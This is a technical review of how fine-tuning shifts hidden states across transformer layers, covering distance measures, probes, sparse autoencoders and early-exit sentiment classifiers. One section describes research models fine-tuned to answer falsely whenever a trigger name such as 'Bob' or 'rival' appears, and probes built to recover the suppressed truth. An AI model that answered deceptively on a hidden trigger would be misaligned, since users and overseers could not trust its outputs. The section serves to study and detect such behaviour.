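ALBERT is also interesting because all its layers share one set of weights. Fine-tuning must therefore have changed every layer's weights by the same amount, yet the late hidden states moved much further than the early ones. The running sum explains how this can happen. Write δ_l for the change in the hidden state after layer l, and mark everything in the fine-tuned model with a prime:

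δ_l = δ_{l−1} + [f′_l(h′_{l−1}) − f_l(h_{l−1})]

Each layer passes on the changes from earlier layers and adds its own. If every layer added a change of the same size, the total after layer 12 would be twice the total after layer 3 for changes in unrelated directions, and four times for changes in the same direction. Hidden states usually grow with depth too, so measuring the change relative to their size offsets some of this accumulation. Even so, a large change in a late hidden state is weak evidence that the late layers' own weights changed more.

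### Billa's 240 runs

Billa made the broadest comparison, covering 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models of 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Nine small models, two of which are not transformers, account for 226 of the runs. Billa computed both distances at seven depths, from 10 to 100 percent of the stack, using 290 short mathematical and relational texts, and fitted a straight line to the seven points. A positive slope means that change grows towards the output.

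The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs with ordinary training. These runs are not independent, because they come from 38 pairings of a model with a training objective, each trained in five ways. Two of the five ways favour a positive slope, one by freezing the lower half of the layers and the other by giving lower layers smaller learning rates. The other three have no obvious bias of this kind, and the slope was still positive in 113 of their 114 runs.

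A positive slope can still hide a good deal. The runs below used one learning rate for all layers, and the figures are Procrustes distances:

| Model and objective | 10% | 25% | 40% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, hidden words | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| BERT-base, next sentence | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| GPT-2 medium, next word | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
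| Pythia-160m, next word | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-160m, SimCSE | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 0.63 |

SimCSE is a contrastive objective that pulls two encodings of the same sentence together and pushes those of different sentences apart. In the SimCSE run, the hidden state at layer 3 of 12 moved further than the one at the last layer, but the fitted slope was still positive.

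The next-sentence run is the closest to a supervised task, because each example has a right answer: whether the second sentence follows the first. It moved BERT's layer 3 four times as far as training on hidden words did. Billa traces the large changes to the pretrained head for this task, which predicted "yes" for 88 percent of the examples although only half were true pairs. A head that starts out badly wrong produces strong, consistent gradients in the layers below it. This is roughly what Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts, although it is a single case.

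Most of the other objectives are continued pretraining or contrastive learning rather than supervised tasks, and the training text is always Wikipedia. None of the runs used a new, untrained head, which is the case where damage to the lower layers is, in theory, most likely. The results are therefore better evidence about continued pretraining than about turning a model into a classifier.

Billa also calculated the last layer's share of the total change, taking the total as the sum of 1 − CKA over the seven depths. The share was 42 percent in BERT-base and 99 percent in GPT-2 (the detailed table has 41.4 and 98.0). The GPT-2 share depends heavily on the distance measure. For the GPT-2 run in the table above, it is 98 percent by CKA but 56 percent by Procrustes distance. Neither share measures how much the last layer itself contributed, because the distance at each depth includes the changes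 from all the layers below.

The slope also depended on the objective. In eight of the nine small models, it tended to be steeper when the new objective's gradient at the last layer differed more from the pretraining objective's. Model size mattered less. Billa tried two objectives on each of six larger models and found positive slopes in all 12 cases, and the next-word slopes were close to those of the small models. However, the runs above 1.4 billion parameters used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning.

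### Equalising the updates

Perhaps the early layers move little simply because they receive small updates. To test this, Billa rescaled every layer's update after each training step:

ΔW_l ← ΔW_l · τ‖W_l‖ / ‖ΔW_l‖, with τ = 0.001

Each layer's weights then changed by 0.1 percent of their own size per step, in whatever direction the optimiser had chosen.

Whether the slope stayed positive depended partly on how the layers are built. BERT, OPT and GPT-2 use sequential blocks, in which each layer runs attention first and feeds the result to a small network. Pythia and CodeGen use parallel blocks, in which both parts receive the same hidden state and the layer adds their outputs. The slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases with sequential blocks but in only 2 of 8 with parallel blocks, or 3 if a slope of 0.018 counts.

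| Model | Blocks | Word prediction: ordinary → equalised | SimCSE: ordinary → equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | sequential | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.67 |
| OPT-125m | sequential | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.33 → −0.23 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.85 → −0.01 |
| Pythia-160m | parallel | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.42 → −0.11 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.40 → −0.15 |

The difference between the two designs did not hold in larger models. With equalised updates on next-word prediction, OPT-1.3B had a slope of 0.10 and Pythia-1.4B had a slope of 0.27, so the parallel design now had the steeper slope. With only one model of each design at that size, it is hard to say what causes the difference.

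In runs where the slope vanished, the distance often still varied with depth. Pythia-160m's slope on next-word prediction was zero because the distance rose from 0.37 near the input to 0.96 at 40 percent depth, then fell to 0.48 at the end. With SimCSE, GPT-2's hidden states moved by about 1 at every depth, which leaves little room below the maximum of 1.41 for a slope to show. Billa's explanation is that contrastive objectives give these models almost no gradient in the early layers, so the rescaling amplifies what is mostly noise. If so, those runs are weak evidence of how early layers respond to a useful training signal.

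The slopes that remained are also weaker evidence than they seem, because changes accumulate from layer to layer even when all the updates are equal. The distances are more informative. When BERT-base was trained to predict hidden words, making the updates equal raised the distance moved at 10 percent depth from 0.09 to 0.29, but at the last layer only from 0.34 to 0.51. So early layers can move substantially when their updates are large enough, and small updates are probably a large part of why they usually move little.

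### Instruction-tuned models and the middle block

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* covers instruction tuning (SFT on requests paired with good answers), the main gap in Billa's runs. It compares the released base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo2 with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Besides CKA, it uses the cosine between a text's hidden states before and after tuning, and the mean shift, which is the distance between the average hidden states of the two versions.

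In the 64-layer OLMo2-32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56 and then fell to roughly 0.94 at the last layer. The mean shift was below 1 in most layers but climbed above 12 in the final five. This jump is exaggerated because hidden states become much larger in the last fifth of these models, and the mean shift doesn't correct for size. Weight changes varied less between layers. When the researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model themselves, the attention weights changed by about 0.05 in the early layers and a little over 0.10 in the last.

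They call the middle layers, from 20 to 80 percent of the depth, the stable part of the model. But the earliest layers are just as stable by CKA, so how far each layer moves doesn't set the middle apart. Their case for treating the middle layers as the stable part depends on two interventions.

In the first, they swapped blocks of layers between the base and instruction-tuned models. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, swapping the first fifth of the layers in the 13-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.2, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.3. These differences are small enough that they could easily be noise.

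The second experiment is stronger. It divided each model into five blocks and trained LoRA additions in only some of them, with about the same number of trainable weights each time. On grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K), OLMo2-7B scored 37.5 percent with one well-chosen block trained, compared with 28 percent for LoRA in all layers. The gains were smaller in larger models, at 30 versus 27 percent with 13 billion parameters and 32 versus 29 percent with 32 billion. Training only the first block gave 22 percent in the 13-billion model and 25 percent in the 32-billion model. In a test of recognising toxic text that used ten blocks, the score rose from 45.0 percent for the first block to 47.7 for the fifth, then fell to 38.2 for the last.

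The researchers tried several combinations of blocks, so the best score in each model probably somewhat overstates how well the method works. The paper is inconsistent about whether it counts from the input or the output. If it counts from the input, as the main text implies, the best block in the 7-billion-parameter model covers 20 to 40 percent of the depth and so lies partly in the early layers. In the *DiaBlo* experiment on Llama3-8B, training the first eight of 32 layers worked best on the same arithmetic problems. The two experiments gave different results for the first layers, but in both, training only the last layers, whose states move most in full fine-tuning, worked badly.

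*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) also suggests that the middle layers matter most to fine-tuning. The researchers reset five neighbouring layers of fine-tuned models at a time to their pretrained weights and measured how much the loss rose. It rose most when they reset layers in the middle, and which layers mattered most hardly depended on the training data. These tended to be the layers where hidden states change abruptly from one layer to the next, which CKA can detect before any fine-tuning. This correlation was almost absent in the base version of Llama-2-7B.

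This is compatible with the late states moving most. A weight change in the middle alters every state above it, so part of the movement at the end comes from the middle. The reset test can't show how much the first layers matter, because the two outermost layers at each end were never at the centre of a block.

### Do the accounts agree on the earliest layers?

Studies, including several smaller ones, mostly agree that the earliest hidden states move less than the last ones during fine-tuning. In a case study with 150 prompts, *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) found that the early layers kept their structure and that the third-to-last layer diverged most. *SliceFine* (2025) compared models before and after supervised training on several classification tasks. The upper layers drifted in the sentiment and grammar tasks, but in two paraphrase tasks even the final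 layer stayed close to its starting point.

The very first states are sometimes an exception. In Billa's next-word runs, GPT-2's hidden states moved more at 10 percent depth than at 25 percent, even with the lower half of the layers frozen, when the distances were 0.09 and 0.02. The likely cause is the embedding table, which supplies the first layer's input and probably kept training. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a robot-control model with a language-model backbone. Two versions trained differently to produce actions differed mainly in the final third of the backbone, but their states also differed slightly at layer 0, which the paper attributes to their input embeddings.

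The studies agree much less on whether a small early change matters. In the word-prediction runs, Procrustes distances near the input are typically around 0.1, the same as in the example where fine-tuning erased a whole direction. CKA would barely change in that case, and averaging over tokens can dilute a change that affects only a few of them. The evidence therefore supports the claim that early states usually move less, but they could still lose something a readout needs.

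### What distance can show

A small change in an early layer can grow as it passes through the later layers, which transform it by the same chain of Jacobians that carries the gradient back down. If each of 24 later layers stretched the change by 10 percent, it would be almost ten times as large at the end. Later layers can also shrink a change or be unaffected by it, as Hao and colleagues' resets of single early layers in BERT suggest.

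Fine-tuning can change a layer a lot without changing the model's final prediction, for example if it rotates all the layer's states and the next layer undoes the rotation. Cosine similarity could show this as a large change, while CKA and Procrustes distance would show none. A readout fitted before fine-tuning could still fail at that layer, but one refitted afterwards would work as well as before.

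Even the two measures that allow for rotation can rank a reversible change as larger than one that destroys information. Suppose the states vary equally along two directions and fine-tuning stretches one of them tenfold. The Procrustes distance is then 0.67, although a refitted linear readout can recover everything by dividing the stretched direction by ten. Erasing a direction in the earlier example destroyed the information along it but gave a distance of only 0.10.

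The distance between models' hidden states is at best a moderate guide to differences in their accuracy. Ding and colleagues took 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds, and checked whether copies whose hidden states were further from the best copy's were less accurate on a test designed to catch shortcuts. The rank correlation, averaged over layers, was 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA. For smaller BERT models pretrained with different seeds, the correlation for Procrustes distance was only 0.24 on a test with antonyms and 0.07 on one with numbers.

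Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared how much parts of a model changed with how much the task depended on them. They fully fine-tuned four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, on sentiment, question answering and translation. The hidden states changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. To find out which parts the task depended on, the researchers corrupted the input, for instance by masking the words that carried the sentiment, and estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the drop in the correct answer's score. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, which were often not the layers whose attention patterns had changed most. A component can be important without changing much if pretraining had already made it useful for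 the task.

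## What each layer still encodes after fine-tuning

Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier trained on frozen hidden states, to test whether a given piece of information can still be read from those states after fine-tuning. They can't infer this from how far the states have moved. In most such tests, the early layers kept nearly everything they had encoded before fine-tuning, and later layers lost more.

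### How a probe works

A probe works like an exit classifier fitted to a fixed model, but the label can be anything, including a property the model never has to output, such as whether a word is a noun. A common choice is logistic regression,

P(label = 1) = σ(w · h_l + b)

where w is a vector of weights, b an offset, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

Researchers need to refit a probe after fine-tuning, because the old one may fail even if the layer still encodes the information in a different form. Old probes sometimes still work, though. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two fine-tuned versions of each model. The direction from the average harmless state to the average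 harmful one turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A linear probe's score depends only on a state's position along the probe's weight vector, so movement perpendicular to that vector doesn't affect it.

AUC also stays the same if all scores rise equally, although that could make a fixed cut-off useless. Tsatsos mostly read layers at or above the middle (typically layer 17 of 32 in the Llama model), so the result provides little evidence about old readouts in early layers.

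A refitted probe can also mislead if it is strong enough to learn the task by itself. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) trained probes on a BERT with random weights, which cannot have learned any grammar. For parts of speech, these probes still reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here out of 100) of 83.9, compared with 97.5 on the pretrained model. A random network's output still identifies the input word, and a probe can memorise that "table" is usually a noun. So if fine-tuning erased parts of speech from a layer but left the identity of each word, a refitted probe would still label most words correctly, which could hide the loss.

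A simple probe can learn less by itself, but it may miss information encoded in a more complicated form. One way to account for what a probe learns by itself is to train the same probe on labels assigned to words at random and subtract that accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes another check. Small nonlinear probes recovered the two numbers in an addition problem almost perfectly at layer 5, but they could recover the first digit of the sum reliably only in deeper layers. If the probes had been doing the addition, they should have been able to recover that digit at layer 5 too.

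### Grammar in BERT and its relatives

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT on three tasks: inference between sentences, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and dependency parsing, which marks the grammatical links between words. They then refitted probes for eight linguistic properties. Four of them are shown here, with F1 before fine-tuning and the change after it:

| Property | Before | Inference | Question answering | Parsing | Random weights |
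|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 | −13.61 |
| Phrases | 84.35 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 | −12.88 |
| Semantic roles | 92.87 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 | −15.04 |
| Relations between entities | 79.50 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 | −40.53 |

They concluded that fine-tuning does not erase linguistic information and that the changes are no larger than the variation between runs, about 0.7 points. The first conclusion holds up, but the second understates the changes, because the drop of 2.9 points for semantic roles is about four times that variation.

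A second probe tested each layer separately, which these scores do not do. It measured whether distances between hidden states match distances in a sentence's parse tree. After the model was fine-tuned on inference or question answering, the probe did slightly worse, mainly at the last layer. After fine-tuning on parsing, it did better from layer 5 onwards.

The hidden states changed at similar depths. Merchant and colleagues measured this with a method related to CKA, which correlates the similarities between tokens before and after fine-tuning. The question-answering model stayed similar to the pretrained one up to layer 7, and in the inference model the correlation was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The parsing model diverged from the pretrained one at layers 4 and 5, and parsing was also the first task to get worse as they froze more of the lower layers during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning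 on parsing therefore changed most of the model, down to the edge of the early layers, where the refitted probe found more grammatical information than before.

The probes may have underestimated forgetting because they mostly used texts from outside the fine-tuning dataset. Hidden states changed much more on texts from that dataset than on ordinary Wikipedia sentences.

Fine-tuning reduced probe accuracy more in RoBERTa and XLNet than in BERT. In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) fine-tuned the 12-layer versions of all three models on six tasks and refitted linear probes at every layer. In BERT, probes for parts of speech and phrases were as accurate as before fine-tuning up to layer 9 on most tasks. In RoBERTa and XLNet, accuracy began to fall at around layer 5, and in higher layers it fell by more than 35 percent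 in RoBERTa and 70 percent in XLNet.

The lower layers kept most of their linguistic knowledge after fine-tuning, while the upper layers lost theirs. Durrani and colleagues describe this as knowledge moving into the lower layers, and the neurons most useful to the probes were indeed found lower down after fine-tuning. But the lower layers don't seem to have gained anything, because in RoBERTa and XLNet the probes were less accurate at every layer than before fine-tuning, though by less than 2 percent at the better layers.

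How much grammatical information the upper layers lost also depended on the task. They lost it after training on sentiment, on MNLI (inference between sentences) and on QNLI (matching questions to answers), but kept it after training on three other tasks. Durrani and colleagues suggest that those three depend more on grammar. But those three also have only a few thousand training examples each, while the tasks that caused the loss have tens or hundreds of thousands, so longer training could explain the difference equally well.

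Fine-tuning can also remove information because the new task has no use for it. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, probed for the function of prepositions, such as whether "at" marks a time or a place. They trained a two-layer network on the last layer's states and got these results:

| BERT fine-tuned on | Accuracy for preposition function |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.75% |
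| Preposition function | 89.58% |
| Preposition role, a related task | 88.53% |
| Part of speech | 83.24% |

Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same label, so fine-tuning on it moves their representations closer together, but the probe has to distinguish between them. Zhou and Srikumar trained each probe from scratch, so the drop in performance is real for this kind of probe, though they measured it only at the last layer.

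During fine-tuning, the average state for each part of speech moved along the two directions with the most variation by between about −3 and 3 at layer 2, and between about −12 and 13 at layer 12. The movements in the lower layers were also concentrated in a few directions. When all the classes move together, a refitted probe has the same arrangement of classes to work with as before.

### Sparse features

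A probe tests for one property that somebody thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder tries to list everything a hidden state contains, by rewriting it as a combination of a few features from a very large set. In its simplest form it computes

c = ReLU(Mh + b)

ĥ = Mᵀc

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and M has many more rows than h has entries. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖c‖₁

so that the reconstruction ĥ is accurate while most of the features in c are zero. People can often interpret the features that remain; one might respond to legal disclaimers, for example.

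Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B on four tasks separately, using 2,000 examples for each (50 for tool use). He passed the hidden states from before and after through the same published autoencoder, which has 262,144 features. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows the effect of a further round of SFT. The table gives cosine similarities between before and after, first for the hidden states and then for the sparse features:

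| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| Arithmetic problems | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |
| Tool use | 0.999 / 0.949 | 0.995 / 0.957 | 0.976 / 0.873 |

(The paper's introduction gives slightly different sparse figures for the first task, including 0.509 at layer 22.)

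Chopra concludes that the hidden states change greatly in meaning even though they look stable. This is possible, because cosine similarity can be very insensitive to such a change. Suppose every hidden state shares a component of length 10, and a second component of length 2, at right angles to the first, distinguishes one text from another. If fine-tuning replaces the second component with one of the same length at right angles to both, the cosine similarity between the old and new hidden states is still 100/104, or about 0.96.

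But autoencoders can also exaggerate a change. The ones Chopra used set a feature to zero whenever its value falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a 4 percent fall from 1.02 to 0.98 makes the feature disappear. Their features also come from the original model's states, so they may describe the new states badly even when those states hold the same information in a slightly different form.

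An autoencoder trained on a base model seems to fit the fine-tuned version better for some models than for others. Tsatsos cites earlier work in which an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85 percent of the chat version's predictive performance, compared with 99.01 percent for one trained on the chat version itself. The same kind of transfer worked poorly in an older Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. Chopra did not fit an autoencoder to the fine-tuned models or test how much a random change of the same size would alter the features. Either test would help separate real change from misfit, and without them the sparse figures can't be read as amounts of lost information. For arithmetic and tool use, the table shows the sparse features diverging slightly more at layer 7 than at layer 13, even though the hidden states had moved less at layer 7, which hints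 that the autoencoders affect the figures.

Chopra also claims that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly disrupts early layers, because 30 features flipped on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. This difference seems to be an artefact of the counting method, which kept the ten most affected features for each direction of change it flagged as unusual, and flagged three directions at layer 7 but one at layer 22. By both cosine measures, layer 7 changed less in the safety model than in the inference and arithmetic models.

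At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68 to 89 percent of the variation in how fine-tuning moved the states, depending on the task, whereas at layer 22 a single direction accounted for only 17 to 33 percent. Zhou and Srikumar saw similarly narrow movements in BERT's early layers. A change along one direction can only damage information stored along that direction, so most other information should remain readable.

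Nadipalli (2025), in *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, avoided the misfit by training separate autoencoders on BERT before and after fine-tuning on film reviews. At layer 3 of 12, the features he examined responded mostly to articles, prepositions and similar words before fine-tuning, and to words like "plot" and "director" afterward. This suggests an early layer had learned something about the task, although the paper's abstract describes the early layers as still general. The evidence is weak because he examined only the three most variable features per layer, and separately trained autoencoders may pick out different features even when the model hasn't changed.

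### Semantic roles and reasoning

Large movement can accompany a gain in information. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, pretrained four small models of 2 to 8 layers and fine-tuned them to find who did what to whom in a sentence. CKA with the pretrained model fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deep layers, while the early layers stayed stable. Those CKA values are far lower than in the instruction-tuned models of the previous section, yet F1 was much higher than with frozen transformer layers:

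| Layers in model | Random frozen layers | Pretrained frozen layers | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 4 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 6 | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 8 | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

The word embeddings of the frozen models kept training, so results from these models don't isolate what pretraining had encoded. Griffiths and Musolesi therefore also probed each layer before any training on the task, and these probes reached an F1 of 10 to 26. They did not probe the layers of the fully fine-tuned models in the same way, so we can't tell whether the stable early layers gained or lost information about roles.

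Fine-tuning on worked reasoning may affect the middle layers differently. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured how widely the hidden states of a prompt's tokens spread out. They take the eigenvalues λ_i of the matrix of similarities between tokens, divide each by their total to get shares p_i, and compute the entropy

S = −Σ p_i log p_i

The entropy S of the hidden states is zero if all tokens have the same state and log n if the states spread evenly over n directions. In models trained to predict the next token, S typically dips in the middle layers. Qwen 2.5-Math, which had further pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions, kept a higher entropy than the ordinary Qwen 2.5.

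Skean and colleagues interpret this as the model preserving more context for multi-step reasoning. But the comparison can't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of the extra pretraining, and higher entropy doesn't necessarily mean more useful information. In their own tests on another model, replacing words with random tokens also raised the entropy, especially in the first few layers. In their results for two fine-tuned versions of Llama3-8B, entropy was higher after unsupervised training and lower after a further supervised stage.

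### Models fine-tuned to answer wrongly

If a model learns to give false answers, its hidden states might stop encoding the true ones. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) by fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, for instance, they learned to accept a sum in "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

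The researchers trained probes on Alice prompts, where the truth and the model's answer agree, and tested them on Bob prompts, where they often don't. A probe that had learned to read the truth would still give it, while one that had learned to read the coming answer would follow Bob. They scored the probes by the share of the gap they recovered:

(AUC of probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the performance of a probe for the truth on Alice prompts, and the floor is how well a probe trained on Bob's answers happens to match the truth. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between them. When trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it recovered 75 percent, with an AUC of 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

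These figures come from whichever layer first satisfied

AUC_l − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUC_max − 0.5)

on Alice prompts. In other words, it is the first layer where a probe does nearly as well as at the best layer. The choice matters because the probes behaved differently with depth. Early layers gave little signal of any kind. Middle layers let the probe recover the truth on Bob prompts, and in later layers the probe sometimes followed the model's false answer.

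Even the last layer still encoded the truth on Bob prompts. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe there on those prompts with the correct labels, it reached an AUC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 on Alice prompts. So the failures in late layers were mostly due to a mismatch in how the truth is read out from the two kinds of prompt. Most of the models were fine-tuned with LoRA, but full fine-tuning gave similar results, with an average recovery across all probing methods of 53 percent, compared with 56 percent for LoRA.

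*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a sharper version of this reversal in models that treat an "ally" differently from a "rival". Some of these models learned from rewards instead of labelled answers. In the later layers, a probe trained only on ally prompts ranked false above true for rivals. In most tests, a probe trained on both kinds of prompt reached a perfect ranking at some layer and kept it at every later layer measured. On a harder task, where the model had to infer the truth, this probe stayed at chance through layer 16.

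Early layers can still affect how the model uses what it encodes. Laubrock asked six pretrained models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes distinguished the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, the change arose during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). He then combined the early layers of one checkpoint with the later layers of another and found that the change came from the early layers' weights.

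From the middle layers onwards, Laubrock could transfer the change between checkpoints by swapping the hidden states of tokens after the text, such as those of the question, but not by swapping the states of the text itself. In another of his experiments, adding 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments to the fine-tuning data shifted the answers considerably but barely changed the probes on the text's own tokens. A probe on those tokens can therefore miss a change that strongly affects a prediction read at the end of the prompt.

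### Which case fits the early layers

The evidence best supports a small change in early layers, with little linguistic information lost. On most tasks, BERT's probes kept their accuracy well beyond the early layers, and in RoBERTa and XLNet the shortfall at the better layers was under 2 percent. Fine-tuning on parsing, the task that changed BERT most deeply, let refitted probes recover more information.

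It is plausible, but mostly untested, that readouts trained before fine-tuning become less accurate on the early layers afterward. Even a small shift in a few directions could cause this, and Tsatsos showed that old probes keep working for only one kind of label, mostly in the middle and later layers.

If an answer takes several steps to work out and an early layer predicts it poorly, the answer was probably never readable at that layer. In Mallen and colleagues' models, the early layers gave little signal even on Alice prompts, where fine-tuning had taught the model to answer correctly. The arithmetic probes likewise found the two numbers at layer 5 but not their sum.

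These experiments leave a gap for simpler labels such as sentiment, which may be readable in early layers because a classifier can partly guess them from single words. Most of the layer-by-layer probes tested grammar in models of about 100 million parameters. None of the experiments fitted separate probes to the early layers of a large language model before and after SFT for the label it was being fine-tuned to predict.

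## A sentiment-classification experiment in which early accuracy fell

Hůla and colleagues used classifiers to predict sentiment from every layer of four language models, once with the models frozen and once with fine-tuning. In one model, fine-tuning raised accuracy in the later layers but lowered it in the earlier ones. This surprised them because their training loss rewarded correct predictions at every layer. The drop may well be real, but the experiment can't show whether the early layers lost information about sentiment or the classifiers fitted those layers less well.

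### The two arms

The researchers used the developers' instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3n-E4B (35 layers), Llama-3.1-8B (32), Llama-3.2-3B (28) and Qwen2.5-7B (28). They used three sets of English reviews: Steam game reviews with two classes, a mixed collection called MMS with three, and Amazon product reviews with five. From each set they took 10,000 reviews for training and 5,000 for testing, with balanced classes and at least ten sentences per review.

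Each layer has its own small classifier, which reads an average of that layer's hidden states, first over the tokens of each sentence and then over the sentences. In the frozen arm, training adjusts only the classifiers. In the fine-tuned arm, it also adjusts LoRA additions of rank 64, using the combined loss

ℒ = λ_1 ℒ_1 + λ_2 ℒ_2 + … + λ_L ℒ_L

where ℒ_l is the cross-entropy at layer l, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier there gives to the correct class. The weight λ is 0.8 for the last layer and 0.1 for every other layer.

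For Gemma's 35 layers, the loss weights add up to 0.8 + 34 × 0.1 = 4.2. The last layer has 19 percent of that total, and the 34 earlier layers share the other 81 percent, or about 2.4 percent each. Because training included every layer's loss, the result isn't direct evidence of what a final-only loss would do, though that would presumably give early predictions even less support.

A share of 2.4 percent may be too small to protect an early prediction. The hidden state after the third layer feeds every later layer, so 32 other losses also affect it, and the last of them has eight times the weight of the third layer's loss. In the two-dimensional example from the theory section, with an intermediate loss weighted at an eighth of the final loss, the early score would fall from 1 to 0.56, hardly better than the 0.5 without the intermediate loss. The third layer probably fares better than this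 example suggests, because the classifiers just above it read almost the same state and train on the same labels, so their losses should help it too. Hůla and colleagues chose the weights that gave the best accuracy. They found that weights rising quadratically with depth, as in the early-exit training method LayerSkip, did about as well, but they report no results for heavier weights on the early layers.

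### Exits by layer and by sentence

To measure exit by layer, the researchers found the first layer whose classifier came within 2 percentage points of the best layer's accuracy on the test reviews, and stopped processing every review there. The speed-up is the total number of layers divided by the number run. They count layers from 0, so stopping Gemma at layer 14 means running 15 of its 35 layers, a speed-up of 2.3. A method that chose a layer for each review separately could stop earlier on the easy ones, so the researchers are wrong to call this speed-up the most that any layer-wise method could achieve.

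Their main proposal is to combine exiting by layer with exiting by sentence. The system reads a review one sentence at a time and uses more layers with each sentence, three more for Gemma on a ten-sentence review. The first sentence goes through three layers. When the second sentence arrives, it goes through six, and the first goes through its next three. This works because a sentence's hidden states in these models depend only on the text up to that point.

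Every layer makes a prediction for every sentence it processes. For each class, the system adds up the confidence gaps that exceed a first threshold, and it stops when any class's total passes a second. For the frozen Llama-3.1-8B on the three-class data, the best thresholds were 0.4 and 27.74. No gap can exceed 1, so the system needs at least 28 predictions for the same class, and with ten sentences it can't stop before the fourth.

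The researchers then compared the two arms in detail for Gemma on the three-class data, again allowing a loss of 2 points:

| Gemma-3n, three classes | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Speed-up by layer | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Speed-up by layer and sentence | 4.6 | 1.9 |

If one unit of work is one sentence passing through one layer, the system has done 3s² units out of 350 after s sentences of a ten-sentence review. A speed-up of 4.6 therefore means stopping after about five sentences and 15 layers, and a speed-up of 1.9 means stopping after nearly eight sentences and 23 or 24 layers.

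To find out why fine-tuning reduced speed so much, the researchers measured Gemma's accuracy at each layer and sentence on 7,100 ten-sentence reviews, each labelled with one of three classes. Their plots show the drop in early accuracy, but the text doesn't state its size. The test set has only 5,000 reviews, so at least 2,100 of these came from somewhere else. If some came from the training set, memorisation might exaggerate the fine-tuned model's gain in the later layers, but it can't explain the early drop because it would raise accuracy.

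### Comparing exits at similar accuracy

The slower exits might seem to confirm that early predictions got worse. With an allowance of 2 points, the exit layers before and after fine-tuning were:

| Model | Two classes | Three classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 14 → 13 | 14 → 19 | 15 → 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 → 9 | 11 → 14 | 10 → 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 → 8 | 10 → 12 | 10 → 12 |
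| Qwen2.5-7B | 12 → 10 | 13 → 15 | 14 → 14 |

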